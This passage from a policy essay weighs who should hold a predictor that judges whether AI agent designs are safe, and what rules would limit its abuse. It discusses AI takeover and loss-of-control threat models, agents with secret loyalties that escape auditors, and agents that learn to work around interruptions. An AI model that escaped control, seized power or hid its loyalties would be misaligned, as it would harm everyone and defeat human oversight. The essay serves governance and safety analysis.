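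Bengio said he made the comparison because he now saw a way to avoid losing control of AI, at least by accident. Someone could still cause a loss of control deliberately by telling the AI to fend for itself, which he considered equally dangerous. According to Wiblin's written summary of the interview, Bengio also thinks people could still use AI that is safe in the technical sense to build a lasting global dictatorship. In a June interview with the Italian broadcaster Rai, he again listed governments' misuse of AI alongside loss of control as one of the main risks.

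Bengio's statement compares the risk of dictatorship with the risk of losing control of AI, and doesn't mean that dictatorship has become more likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of accidental loss of control at 10% and the chance of an AI dictatorship at 5%, then becomes convinced that Scientist AI will cut the first figure to 1%. Dictatorship is now five times as likely as loss of control, although its probability is still 5%. Bengio's comparison depends on how much he trusts his own method, which nobody has yet shown to work at scale, and on whether AI companies adopt it. Someone who doubts either could agree with him about dictatorship and still think loss of control is more likely.

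A method that made powerful agents easier to control could raise the chance of dictatorship. A would-be ruler today has to worry that capable agents will disobey or turn on him. If a predictor could pick out the agents that wouldn't, that deterrent would disappear. So part of what makes Bengio more hopeful about avoiding loss of control should also make him more worried about concentration of power, and he does seem to be.

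### Existing checks and short leads

One objection is that companies and governments already face plenty of checks. A company has to obey courts and regulators, answer to its shareholders and keep its staff. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pressed Bengio on his plan for a coalition of governments, pointing out that companies at least don't have their own armies yet. Governments do, but an elected leader who wanted to use the army at home would need its officers to agree.

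This objection has some historical support. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have become less common in recent decades and have always been rare in established democracies. The greater concern now is backsliding, in which an elected leader uses legal powers to remove checks on their power one by one. Backsliding doesn't require better AI, though better AI would probably make it easier.

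The checks also depend on people. A court's ruling has force because officials carry it out, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI did most of the work, both would be less effective. A government that earned most of its money from AI companies might also care less about its citizens, as some governments that rely on oil revenue do. These effects will be weak while people do most of the work. Even at Anthropic, people were still involved in all AI research in August 2026. The objection is therefore much stronger for the next year or two than for a world with the AI systems that Forethought has in mind.

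Another objection is that leads are too short for anyone to seize power. If rivals caught up in about four months, as open-weight models have recently done on average, they would soon have equally good AI to resist with. How much protection this gives depends on the risk factor.

| Risk factor | Whom the holder must be ahead of | What happens if others catch up in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Agents loyal to one leader | Nobody, if the leader controls the institution that uses them | Little changes inside that institution, whose agents stay loyal |
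| Secret loyalties | The auditors, when they inspect the system | Auditors can find the fault, but the agents may already be in use |
| Exclusive access | Everyone who would resist | The advantage ends, unless the holder has already made it permanent |

Short leads protect well against a company that hopes to overpower a state with better weapons or hacking. They protect much less against a head of state who puts obedient agents into the police and the army, because a foreign company's equally good agents make little difference to that country's citizens. Forethought argues that the risk is serious even when several companies are equally advanced, though much higher when one is far ahead.

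The holder also doesn't need to plan a seizure of power from the start. Forethought's researchers think many people would take power if an easy chance came up, but not otherwise. This is a problem for the safe-lead argument, which relies on a careful holder staying trustworthy. A holder that was sincere when it got the predictor may change its mind once it has a large lead, a crisis to deal with and few people left who can object. But removing the easy chances would stop people who wouldn't work hard to create them, which is a reason for some optimism.

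### When unsafe rivals are the greater danger

Supporters of a safe lead can accept all this and still argue that a careless rival's agents would be worse. A single careful holder of the predictor might be more likely to become a tyrant than several competing holders, but less likely to let a dangerous agent escape.

Suppose that with several competing holders there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against everyone's wishes, and a 1% chance that some group of people seizes power. With one careful holder, the chances are 4% and 5%. Let h be how bad rule by such a group would be compared with an AI takeover, which counts as 1. The expected harm is 0.10 + 0.01h with several holders and 0.04 + 0.05h with one. The single holder is better if

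0.04 + 0.05h < 0.10 + 0.01h

which means h must be less than 1.5. In these invented numbers the single holder adds up to 9% and the competing holders to 11%, yet anyone who thinks human tyranny would be twice as bad as an AI takeover should prefer the competing holders.

More generally, h has to be below the fall in the chance of an AI takeover divided by the rise in the chance of a human one. If the single holder only cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 8%, h would have to be below 0.5. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the calculation shows why people who agree about the risks can disagree about whether to have a single holder. It also shows why a group's chance of seizing power matters even to people who worry mainly about rogue AI. Forethought advises against putting AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

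### Rule by a few people or by a misaligned AI

People who study these risks disagree about the value of h. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The usual argument that its rule would be worse than a human's is that it might have no use for people. It could kill everyone, perhaps only to take the resources they live on. Even a selfish human ruler probably cares about some of the things that make life valuable, such as friendship, family and music. He or she would also need or want other people around, and they might eventually have some influence.

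Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, described his post *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) as rough notes. In it, he pointed out that current AI models are often kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers can choose what training rewards and can watch how an AI behaves. He acknowledged that future systems might be trained less to be kind and more to get work done, which could make them worse.

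A good reply to Davidson is that a takeover is itself evidence about whoever carried it out. If an AI seized power against its makers' wishes, their training failed, so the good behavior of today's chatbots may tell us little about it. But the same reasoning counts against human rulers, since people who seize a country by force are probably more ruthless than most.

The two kinds of ruler might also do different harm. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might kill them, but it would have no reason to humiliate or torture them. Human rulers have humiliated and tortured people out of revenge, belief or enjoyment. Someone who thinks everyone dying is the worst outcome will tend to fear the AI more, while someone who thinks a long period of cruelty could be worse than death may fear the human more. A person's view of h therefore depends partly on their values, so better forecasts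 would not settle it.

In the past, bad rulers died, and their successors sometimes relaxed their rule. Forethought's researchers think such relaxation might not follow a coup with advanced AI, because the leader could use AI systems to keep pursuing the same goals long into the future. A coup in the leading AI country might also give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world, leaving no free country to help from outside. These possibilities weaken the argument that human rule is better because people could eventually recover from it.

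A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with agents that only seemed loyal, and that the agents might later take power for themselves. A predictor that could reliably identify which agents would stay under control would make that second takeover less likely. This would protect the population from the AI but would also keep the human ruler in power for longer.

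## Who should hold the predictor

A predictor that picks out obedient agents would be dangerous if a would-be ruler held it, and if everyone held it, it would also help careless developers. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three catastrophic risks from advanced AI: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Restricting the predictor to a few people lowers the risk of chaos and raises the risk of concentrated power, while releasing it does the opposite. Either choice could end in loss of control, through the mistakes of one holder or many.

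A company, a state, an independent nonprofit or a coalition of states could realistically hold the predictor, or several organisations could each have their own.

| Holder | Who could abuse it | Who could stop the abuse | Lead it could spend on caution | Guarding secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its executives | Its government, courts and staff | Months, with investors impatient | Fair, though staff leave for rivals |
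| One state | Its leader | Courts, parliament and officials, while they still can | Probably the longest | Good |
| Independent nonprofit | Its directors, or whoever supplies its chips | Its funders and its host government | Short without a partner | Weak against foreign spies |
| Coalition of states | A majority of members, or the country with the machines | The other members | Long only if the main rivals join | Weaker with each member |
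| Several separate holders | Each holder, in its own domain | The other holders | Almost none | Many places to steal from |

### One company

Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, wrote that control of advanced AI was already extraordinarily concentrated, and asked who would control it and to what ends. If nothing changes, a company will probably hold any full-scale predictor, because Bengio expects training one from scratch to cost billions of dollars.

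He had argued against this kind of holder a year earlier in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. He reasoned that investors expect rising revenue, so they push companies to expand their market share. Companies under that pressure don't share important discoveries with competitors, and one of them may end up with something that nobody else can counter. He also pointed out that an AI that can't act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. A company with a predictor would therefore be under pressure to put an agentic scaffold around it and sell the result. The company would also lose a little revenue with every answer the guardrail withheld.

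This argument rests on incentives, which companies sometimes resist. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some speed in 2026 to improve their safeguards. But neither had to choose between months of extra checking and a product that no rival could match, as the holder of a good predictor would.

Governments can stop a company quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government in mid-2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. That is reassuring for anyone who fears a chief executive with a private predictor, but less so for people outside the United States, who can lose access overnight and have no vote in the decision. A government that can order a company to switch off its models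 might also be able to order it to answer the government's questions first. So even if a company holds the predictor, its government may control it whenever the stakes are high.

### One state

A state could take the predictor openly instead. It would be better than a company at protecting the weights from spies, and it could wait, since it has no shareholders. It could also screen designs in secret, which would give it the long, quiet lead that the safe-lead argument needs, but its citizens wouldn't see what it was doing either.

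Bengio's objection in 2023 applied even to democracies. He warned that governments might want to use advances in AI to dominate other countries militarily or economically, or to defeat political opponents at home. He argued that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced systems and a political crisis crippled its democracy, everyone would be in danger. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours more bluntly that the power AI can give could corrupt a single government.

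He also thinks that dictators make worse decisions about dangerous technology. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which considers only one interpretation of reality. He sees democratic decision-making as closer to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all the plausible interpretations. The comparison is loose. Democracies have also gone to war over mistaken beliefs they held confidently, and a dictator could also use Bayesian answers from a good predictor if he was willing to believe them.

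Forethought, the group that studied AI-enabled coups, considered the strongest version of the case for state control in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It asked whether Western countries should merge their leading AGI projects into one, probably closely tied to the US government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might race harder in response. The single project would have fewer places to protect and help from the government's security experts, but it would also be a more valuable target for spies.

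They found the effect on power easier to judge. After a merger, no other Western project could act as a check, the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI, and the merged project would have a close relationship with the government supposed to supervise it. They tentatively guessed that merging would be a mistake, mainly because of this effect on power. They also thought it mattered more to make either arrangement a good one than to push for one over the other.

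Someone who fears an AI takeover much more than a human one could accept all their analysis and still favour the merger. But if the state held the predictor, the people who could abuse it would also control the police and the army. A company that abused it would still have to find someone to enforce its will.

### LawZero as a candidate

An independent nonprofit could hold the predictor, since it has no shareholders or army. LawZero is the obvious candidate because it is building the predictor. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he had founded a nonprofit to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives and wanted to explore how a trustworthy predictor could help people design safe agents. Answering questions about agent designs is therefore part of the organisation's purpose.

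BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio also founded, and that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". In January 2026, LawZero named Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, to chair its board. The other members included Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

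Donors first funded LawZero, which reportedly started with US$30 million (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size for safety benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put the total raised by then at more than US$35 million.

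On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million. Bengio described this commitment in October as more than $200 million, apparently in US dollars. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, or a little over C$160 million. LawZero's release says the organisation will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin, and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C.

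LawZero's donors had given roughly C$50 million, and the governments have promised up to six times as much. An organisation will find it hard to stay independent of the people who provide most of its money. In the release, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, says he wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms", and Karsten Wildberger, his German counterpart, says the project is strengthening Germany's technological sovereignty. Neither minister asks for control over the predictor's answers. But if it began to give valuable answers about agent designs, a government that had paid for it for the sake of sovereignty would struggle to explain why a foreign company was getting them first.

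Funding from two governments is safer than funding from one. Neither provides much more than half the money, so LawZero could refuse a demand from either and survive on a smaller budget. But the computers will all be in Canada. If Canada seized them or switched them off, LawZero would lose the use of its predictor even if Germany objected. If Canada ran the machines itself, it would become the predictor's holder in practice, though not in law. Putting some of the computing in Berlin along with the office would make it harder for Canada to do either.

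Independence also removes some checks. A company's shareholders can sue its directors or replace them, while a nonprofit's directors answer mostly to each other, the law and the funders. A nonprofit board's formal control can also fail when the board uses it. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out. LawZero's board may be in a stronger position because LawZero has no commercial arm in which the staff own shares, but nobody has tested the board's control with a valuable product.

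A nonprofit may not hold the best predictor for long. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, which could then persuade companies to pay for larger systems. If the plan works, a company will hold a much better predictor than LawZero's, and LawZero's influence would depend on what it had made the company agree to beforehand.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

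In 2023, Bengio proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AI. This was two years before the Scientist AI paper, and he did not have a predictor of agent designs in mind, but a predictor that helped people design safe agents would fit the mission.

Governments would pay for most of the work but would not run the laboratories. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the money. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to achieve military or economic dominance. The organisation would also have links to a body like the United Nations, to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power. The laboratories would share safe, useful discoveries with everyone, for example in medicine or on climate.

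He gave several reasons for having more than one laboratory. The laboratories would try different approaches and build on one another's results, which is how most of the early progress in deep learning happened. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of comparable power. And if one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the AI would face several others at least as capable.

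All of this depends on the laboratories sharing results with each other while keeping them from everyone else. Bengio wanted defensive methods to stay confidential because publishing them would help attackers, including rogue AIs that can read the internet, get around them. Each new laboratory makes secrecy harder. If each site independently has a 2% chance each year of losing the predictor's weights to a thief, the chance that at least one of ten sites loses them in a year is about 18%.

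Restricting the research to a few trusted laboratories could also give the people in charge excessive power. Bengio noted that licensing rules and limits on open release could have this effect if they left only a few laboratories able to work on the most dangerous systems. He said the laboratories' mission and governance would have to prevent it.

### A coalition of states

By 2025 Bengio was describing the most advanced AI as a global public good. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarises a talk in which he said that market forces and geopolitical rivalry alone should not decide how people manage AGI. He repeated the argument in his December 2025 essay.

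In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours what this could mean in practice. A group of countries would sign a treaty to develop AI safely and for the benefit of humanity, with ways to verify that each was complying. They would promise not to use AI to dominate one another. In Wiblin's summary, the promise extends to all other countries and covers economic, political and military domination. Companies could do some of the work, but governments would have the final say. The 2023 proposal would instead have kept the laboratories independent of any government.

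Bengio wants a coalition mainly because ten governments deciding together are more likely to withstand one "bad apple" than a single government is to stay good. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of getting a leader who wants to abuse the predictor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, but the chance that six or more do, giving them a majority, is about one in 6,800.

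The calculation supports Bengio only if the bad government can do nothing without a majority. That government can seize the machines if the predictor runs in a data centre on its territory. If every member has a copy of the weights, there are ten holders and the relevant number is 65%. If decisions need everyone's agreement, a single bad member can block the coalition's defences. The chances are probably not independent either, since authoritarian movements often spread between countries and allies share many of the same troubles.

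Wiblin also objected that ten or twenty governments could work together to oppress the rest of the world, or that their leaders could join forces to oppress their own citizens. Bengio replied that the treaty would have to be clear about the mission, that the group should start with democracies that want to act for the public good, and that it should eventually grow to include the whole world. He did not claim this was guaranteed to work. A coalition that stays small and keeps its lead is a more powerful version of the single state, so most of the plan's appeal depends on the promise to let others in.

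A coalition also needs enough capability to matter. Bengio hopes that middle powers such as Canada and Germany could back a safer method that the leading companies have neglected, and so have something to bargain with. The two countries have taken a first step by agreeing in February to cooperate on AI and launching an alliance with other trusted partners in mind (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Unless the United States or China joined, though, such a group would be behind and would have no lead to give up for the sake of caution. If both joined, the coalition would have no rivals and could move as slowly as it liked.

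### Intelsat and its votes

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build a global system of communications satellites, owned and ran an important new technology with some success. It launched its first satellite in 1965. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought's Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose it as a model for an international AGI project. They think it is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

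Each member's votes matched its share of the investment. At the start, the United States had 61%, the countries of Western Europe together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 points from others, or 73.5% in all. The other members had only 39%, so they could not make important decisions without the United States. The Western Europeans could block any important decision by voting together, because the United States and the remaining members had only 69.5%. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped each member's votes at 40%.

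The United States accepted these limits because it needed the other countries. It had the rockets and satellites, but an international phone call also needs a ground station and a telephone company at the other end. A country that led in predictors would need partners less. It might want their chip-making machines, their engineers or their promise not to race, but it could use its predictor's answers about agent designs without anyone's help.

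A vote on how to use satellites is also easier to enforce than a vote on how to use knowledge. An Intelsat member couldn't secretly take its share of a satellite and use it against the others, but anyone who has read why a design works can secretly use that knowledge. Members sharing a predictor also couldn't vote on every question put to it, since an engineer may screen about 250 designs to find one that works. They would have to vote on general rules instead, such as which subjects the predictor may cover, what the guardrail blocks and who may see the answers. Intelsat's voting rules seem useful for those decisions, but they would not stop a member from misusing what it had already learned.

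### The plans of 1946

Nuclear technology is closer to the predictor in this respect. In slides for a talk, Bengio compares the treaties and verification that AI needs with past efforts to avert a nuclear catastrophe. The most ambitious of those efforts led to the Baruch Plan of 1946.

The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March of that year. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote the report, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought that a treaty banning bombs would fail if it relied only on inspectors, because countries would have their own uranium plants and could secretly divert material. They proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries with only the safer uses. Any national enrichment plant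 would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs. Bengio's 2023 network would protect its members in a similar way.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union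 and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Soviet leaders also expected the countries on the board of the proposed international authority to side with the Americans. They were already working on a bomb, so refusing the plan meant a few years of inferiority, while accepting it might have made the inferiority permanent. Some historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, even one with better terms.

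A country that already had a strong predictor would face the same difficulty. Its rivals would ask it to hand over the predictor before they stopped their own projects, and it would ask them to stop first. The best time for an agreement is therefore now, before anyone is known to have a working predictor and while no government knows whether it is ahead or behind. In the model of racing teams, developers also take the most care when they don't know who is ahead.

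Verification might be harder now than in 1946. Mines and enrichment plants are large and easy to recognise, whereas a copy of a predictor's weights fits on a few disks, and asking it about agents leaves almost no trace outside the data centre. An agreement would have to focus on what inspectors can see, mainly chips and large training runs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that researchers should work more on software and hardware for verification, because treaties between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, would depend on it.

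### Several holders, each with a predictor

If no agreement is possible, several companies or states might each build a predictor. The 65% from the earlier calculation would then apply in full, because a holder that went bad could act without anyone's permission. The other holders would have comparable knowledge and could probably resist it, but this would do little for people the bad holder already governed.

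If several organizations hold predictors, outsiders can also compare them. Each holder chooses its own dataset, and a holder that leaves out embarrassing evidence will get a misleading answer about its own agents. If a company's predictor gave a 10% chance that its agents had a secret loyalty and a rival's predictor gave 75%, outsiders would have reason to suspect that at least one dataset was faulty. Comparison would reveal less if the holders bought their data from the same suppliers, because their datasets would share some of the same gaps.

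The drawback of having several equal holders is that none has time to be careful. In the model of racing teams, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows, and equal holders have no lead. In 2026, real developers were more cautious than this model predicts, but their pauses lasted only weeks. Forethought's preference for several projects therefore depends on something besides the market to keep them careful, such as regulation or an agreement among the leaders to slow down together.

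### Releasing it to everyone

Publishing the weights would be the most extreme version of having several holders. Any auditor, journalist or small country with enough computing power could run its own queries, and nobody could monopolise design insight.

Bostrom considered this kind of choice in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, because it spreads useful technology faster. In the longer term, he thought the effects would depend on what a developer is open about. Openness about safety techniques and the developer's goals seemed likely to help, but openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race tighter around the time advanced AI appears. If competitors are equally advanced, a developer whose safety method slows its work or reduces performance will lose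 to one that doesn't use the method.

Open release would also spread power less evenly than it seems to. A free predictor would probably be most useful to those who can afford to build the designs it predicts will work. If a nonprofit with few chips published its designs, it would gain nothing, while a company with plenty of chips could build them at once.

The standard objection to open release is that it also gives the predictor to careless and malicious people. If 1,000 groups around the world had the chips to build a dangerous agent with the predictor's help, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is 63%. A group that wanted to cause harm could remove the guardrail. The release would also be permanent, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

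Defenders of openness can answer that careless people are already building agents and could use the predictor to learn which designs were likely to escape. Some would check and change their plans. But the people most likely to check are the ones who worry about safety, and careless people are more likely to stop asking questions once they learn that a design works. Bostrom's distinction suggests a middle course, in which the holder publishes the predictor's answers about safety and keeps its answers about capability private.

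Even publishing safety warnings needs care, because the most dangerous designs are often the ones that work best. Readers of a warning that a particular agent would copy itself out of its operators' control also learn that the agent would be capable enough to do it. The predictor's holder could instead publish general faults, such as training methods that teach agents to work around interruptions, without naming the complete designs that contain them. That would give other developers much of the safety benefit and little help in building something new. If the policy proved too strict, the holder could release more later.

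## Rules that would limit self-serving use

Self-serving use means using the predictor for the holder's own gain, against the purposes or the people it should serve. A company could make a fortune by using its predictor to design a better and safer agent without wronging anyone, so the rules have to pick out the cases where the holder's gain harms someone else. Outsiders can't always tell from a holder's conduct whether it is self-serving. For example, a holder that publishes general faults but keeps complete designs to itself may be protecting the public or its own business.

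### Hard cases

The most common case will probably be a holder using the predictor to build its own product. This is ordinary business if the holder is a company that paid for the predictor itself and promised nothing to anyone. It is more doubtful for LawZero, because Canadian and German taxpayers are paying it to make AI safer. LawZero could still fairly sell an agent if its funders had agreed in advance and the money went back into its mission. Any holder's product should have to pass the same safety queries as other people's designs, at the same thresholds. A holder that rejects rivals' designs when the predicted risk of escape is above 2%, but accepts its own at up to 7%, is cheating even if 7% would be a reasonable limit for everyone.

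A holder may also withhold a safety finding that a rival needs. Suppose the predictor shows that a training method teaches agents to work around interruptions, and a rival is using that method. If the holder stays silent, the rival may have an accident that drives its customers to the holder, and bystanders may get hurt. The holder can have decent reasons to wait, since the finding could be wrong and a warning could show malicious people where to look for weaknesses. Security researchers, who face the same choice, commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A short delay seems legitimate if somebody outside the organisation knows about the finding. But once the holder believes the finding enough to drop the method from its own agents, it has no good reason to withhold the finding from the rival.

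If the holder checks rivals' designs, someone may have to read a design to find out why the predictor gave it a low score. If the holder's own engineers read it, they benefit from a rival's research without doing it themselves. Reading is legitimate when the rivals know who will read their designs and the readers don't build competing agents. Terms of service that let the holder "improve its products" with submitted designs might make wider use lawful, but that use would still be unfair if customers or regulators require the check and nobody else offers one.

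Sabotage is harder to detect when the controller calls a rival's design unsafe, because honest verdicts will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier screening example, the safety query labeled one in ten safe designs unsafe. If rivals submitted 50 safe designs, it would mislabel about five, and those rivals could not tell whether the verdict was an error or sabotage.

A published verdict can also make itself true. Suppose investors are deciding whether to keep paying for a rival's safety work. If the holder publishes a 60% chance that the rival's agent will cause a serious accident, the investors leave, the rival cuts its tests, and the chance really is 60%. If the holder publishes 10%, the investors stay, the tests go ahead, and the chance is 10%. Either forecast is accurate once it is public. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer a performative fixed point, meaning a value q that satisfies

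q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

where do(Q̃ = q) stands for the act of releasing the answer q. The scaffold has to choose between the fixed points, and they require it to use explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer that makes harm less likely. Under that criterion the holder would publish 10%. A self-serving holder could publish 60%, and the accident would seem to prove it right.

A verdict against a rival's design is legitimate if the predictor's holder set its criteria before knowing whose design it was judging, and if the rival can see the reasons and have someone else repeat the query. Outsiders could also test for bias by submitting the same design twice, once under the rival's name and once under the holder's.

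A holder may also keep results secret "for safety". Outsiders can hardly judge this claim, because explaining why a result is dangerous may be dangerous too. One useful check is whether the holder also keeps the result from its own product teams. If a design is too dangerous for anyone to build, the holder shouldn't sell it. If the holder does sell it, the danger must come from other people knowing how it works, which is plausible for an agent that finds security flaws but much less so for one that books meetings. Secrecy would be easier to accept if an outsider with no stake in the result had read it and agreed, and if the secrecy ended after a year unless the outsider agreed again.

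### Biased assumptions and biased data

All these cases assume that the predictor's answers are honest. But the holder can bias the answers by choosing the prior or the dataset, without touching the guardrail or lying about a result. Bengio and colleagues leave this risk outside their guarantee, but they think steering the predictor through its data would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident.

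Leaving out embarrassing reports is the simplest method, and the earlier example of the three former employees shows how much it can change an answer. A subtler method uses the preference for short explanations, because an explanation's length depends on the language that describes it. Suppose a neutral prior gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, to the hypothesis that agents trained by a rival's method learn to hide their mistakes. If the holder chooses a language that makes this hypothesis three bits shorter and leaves its alternative the same length, the odds rise by a factor of 2^3, to 8 to 9, or 47%.

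Evidence would eventually correct a tilted prior. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise both predictors' probabilities above 99%. But a new kind of agent has no such observations yet, so a tilted prior does the most damage on the design queries where the predictor would be most valuable.

The holder can also decide which records count as plain facts and which as claims. Suppose a company tests its own agent and a rival runs the same test on a similar agent, and both agents pass. Before the tests, the predictor gives each agent a 50% chance of being safe. A safe agent passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, so a pass that enters the dataset as a fact raises the chance to

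0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) = 83%

The company records the rival's result as "the rival said its agent passed". A developer might say that whether or not it was true, so suppose the developer of a safe agent would say it with probability 0.97 and the developer of an unsafe one with probability 0.7. The chance that the rival's agent is safe then rises only from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.7), or 58%. The company could defend this treatment because it measured its own agent but only heard about the rival's. A fairer rule would record both results as claims, or both as facts if a neutral laboratory ran the tests.

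A holder might bias its predictor without meaning to. If the holder tries ten defensible priors and keeps the one whose answers seem most sensible, it may choose the one that favors its own work. Before training begins, it could publish the prior and the rules for sorting data to reduce this risk.

### Rules inside the organisation

The table gives the rule that bears most directly on each abuse and another that could catch what it misses.

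| Abuse | Main rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private queries for the holder's own advantage | Approval by several parties | Records the holder cannot alter |
| Use of rivals' submitted designs | Separation of checking from building | Protection for whistleblowers |
| False verdicts against rivals | Independent rebuilding of the predictor | Blind tests by outside evaluators |
| Biased prior or data | Independent rebuilding with other data | Publication of the prior before training |
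| Silence about a safety finding | A duty to share it by a deadline | Outside evaluators who can see the finding |
| Secrecy that protects profits | Review by outside evaluators | Profit-sharing |

Several of these rules come from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which recommends controls that would hold even against an AI company's most senior executives. The paper suggests that a company could require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without guardrails. The same rule could apply to sensitive design queries, such as questions about a rival's submitted design or about agents that obey one person. If a query needed four approvals from a group of three insiders and two outsiders, at least one outsider would have to agree.

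Approvers, like coalition members, couldn't read every query, so they would have to approve whole categories of question and look closely at the rest. The holder could then split a sensitive question into several ordinary ones. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's secret loyalty from auditors could ask which faults the usual tests miss, and an honest safety team would ask the same question.

A record that the holder can't alter would let other people find such patterns later. The holder could make one using hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text that change completely if the text changes. Each entry in the record contains a query, its answer and the hash of the entry before it. Every evening the holder sends the latest hash to several outsiders. If the holder later rewrites an entry from March, every hash after that entry changes and no longer matches the outsiders' copies. The outsiders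 never need to see the queries.

The record has to contain the whole context x, not only the question. Otherwise the scaffold could add a line to every query about a rival, such as "the developer has dismissed its safety staff", and get a less favorable answer from an unbiased predictor. The hashes can't reveal unrecorded queries, but an auditor could look for them by comparing the record with the computing power used. If the record lists 2 million queries in a day and each takes one second on one chip, they use about 23 chip-days. If the chips were busy for 40 chip-days, someone should explain the other 17. There could be an innocent explanation, and the comparison would miss queries run on a copy of the weights elsewhere.

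Forethought recommends storing a hash of the model's weights in several safe places right after training, so that people can check for tampering. It also recommends that companies review usage logs across many sessions, alongside each user's job, because misuse may show up only as a pattern. Curiosity might explain an engineer's question about one rival's agent, but it probably doesn't explain asking about that rival's weak points every week for three months.

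### Keeping checkers apart from builders

An organisation that checks agents and also builds them has a conflict of interest. Accounting firms have faced a similar conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, which gave the firm a reason to be too lenient. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A predictor's holder that checks its competitors' agents instead has a reason to be too harsh, and it also learns their secrets.

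The weakest form of separation is two teams in one company, with a rule that the checkers may not talk to the builders about submitted designs. Both teams still report to the same chief executive. Putting the checkers in a separate organisation, with its own board and income, removes that link, but the new organisation then needs access to the predictor on terms that the holder can't use to threaten it.

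Some processors could help protect rivals' secrets by keeping their memory encrypted while they work, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A rival could send its encrypted design to such a machine, which would run the query and return the verdict. The record would store the design under a key that only outside evaluators had. Researchers have broken protections of this kind several times, so a rival would still be taking a risk. The predictor's explanations would also be harder to improve, because no person would see the design and notice when an explanation of it was wrong.

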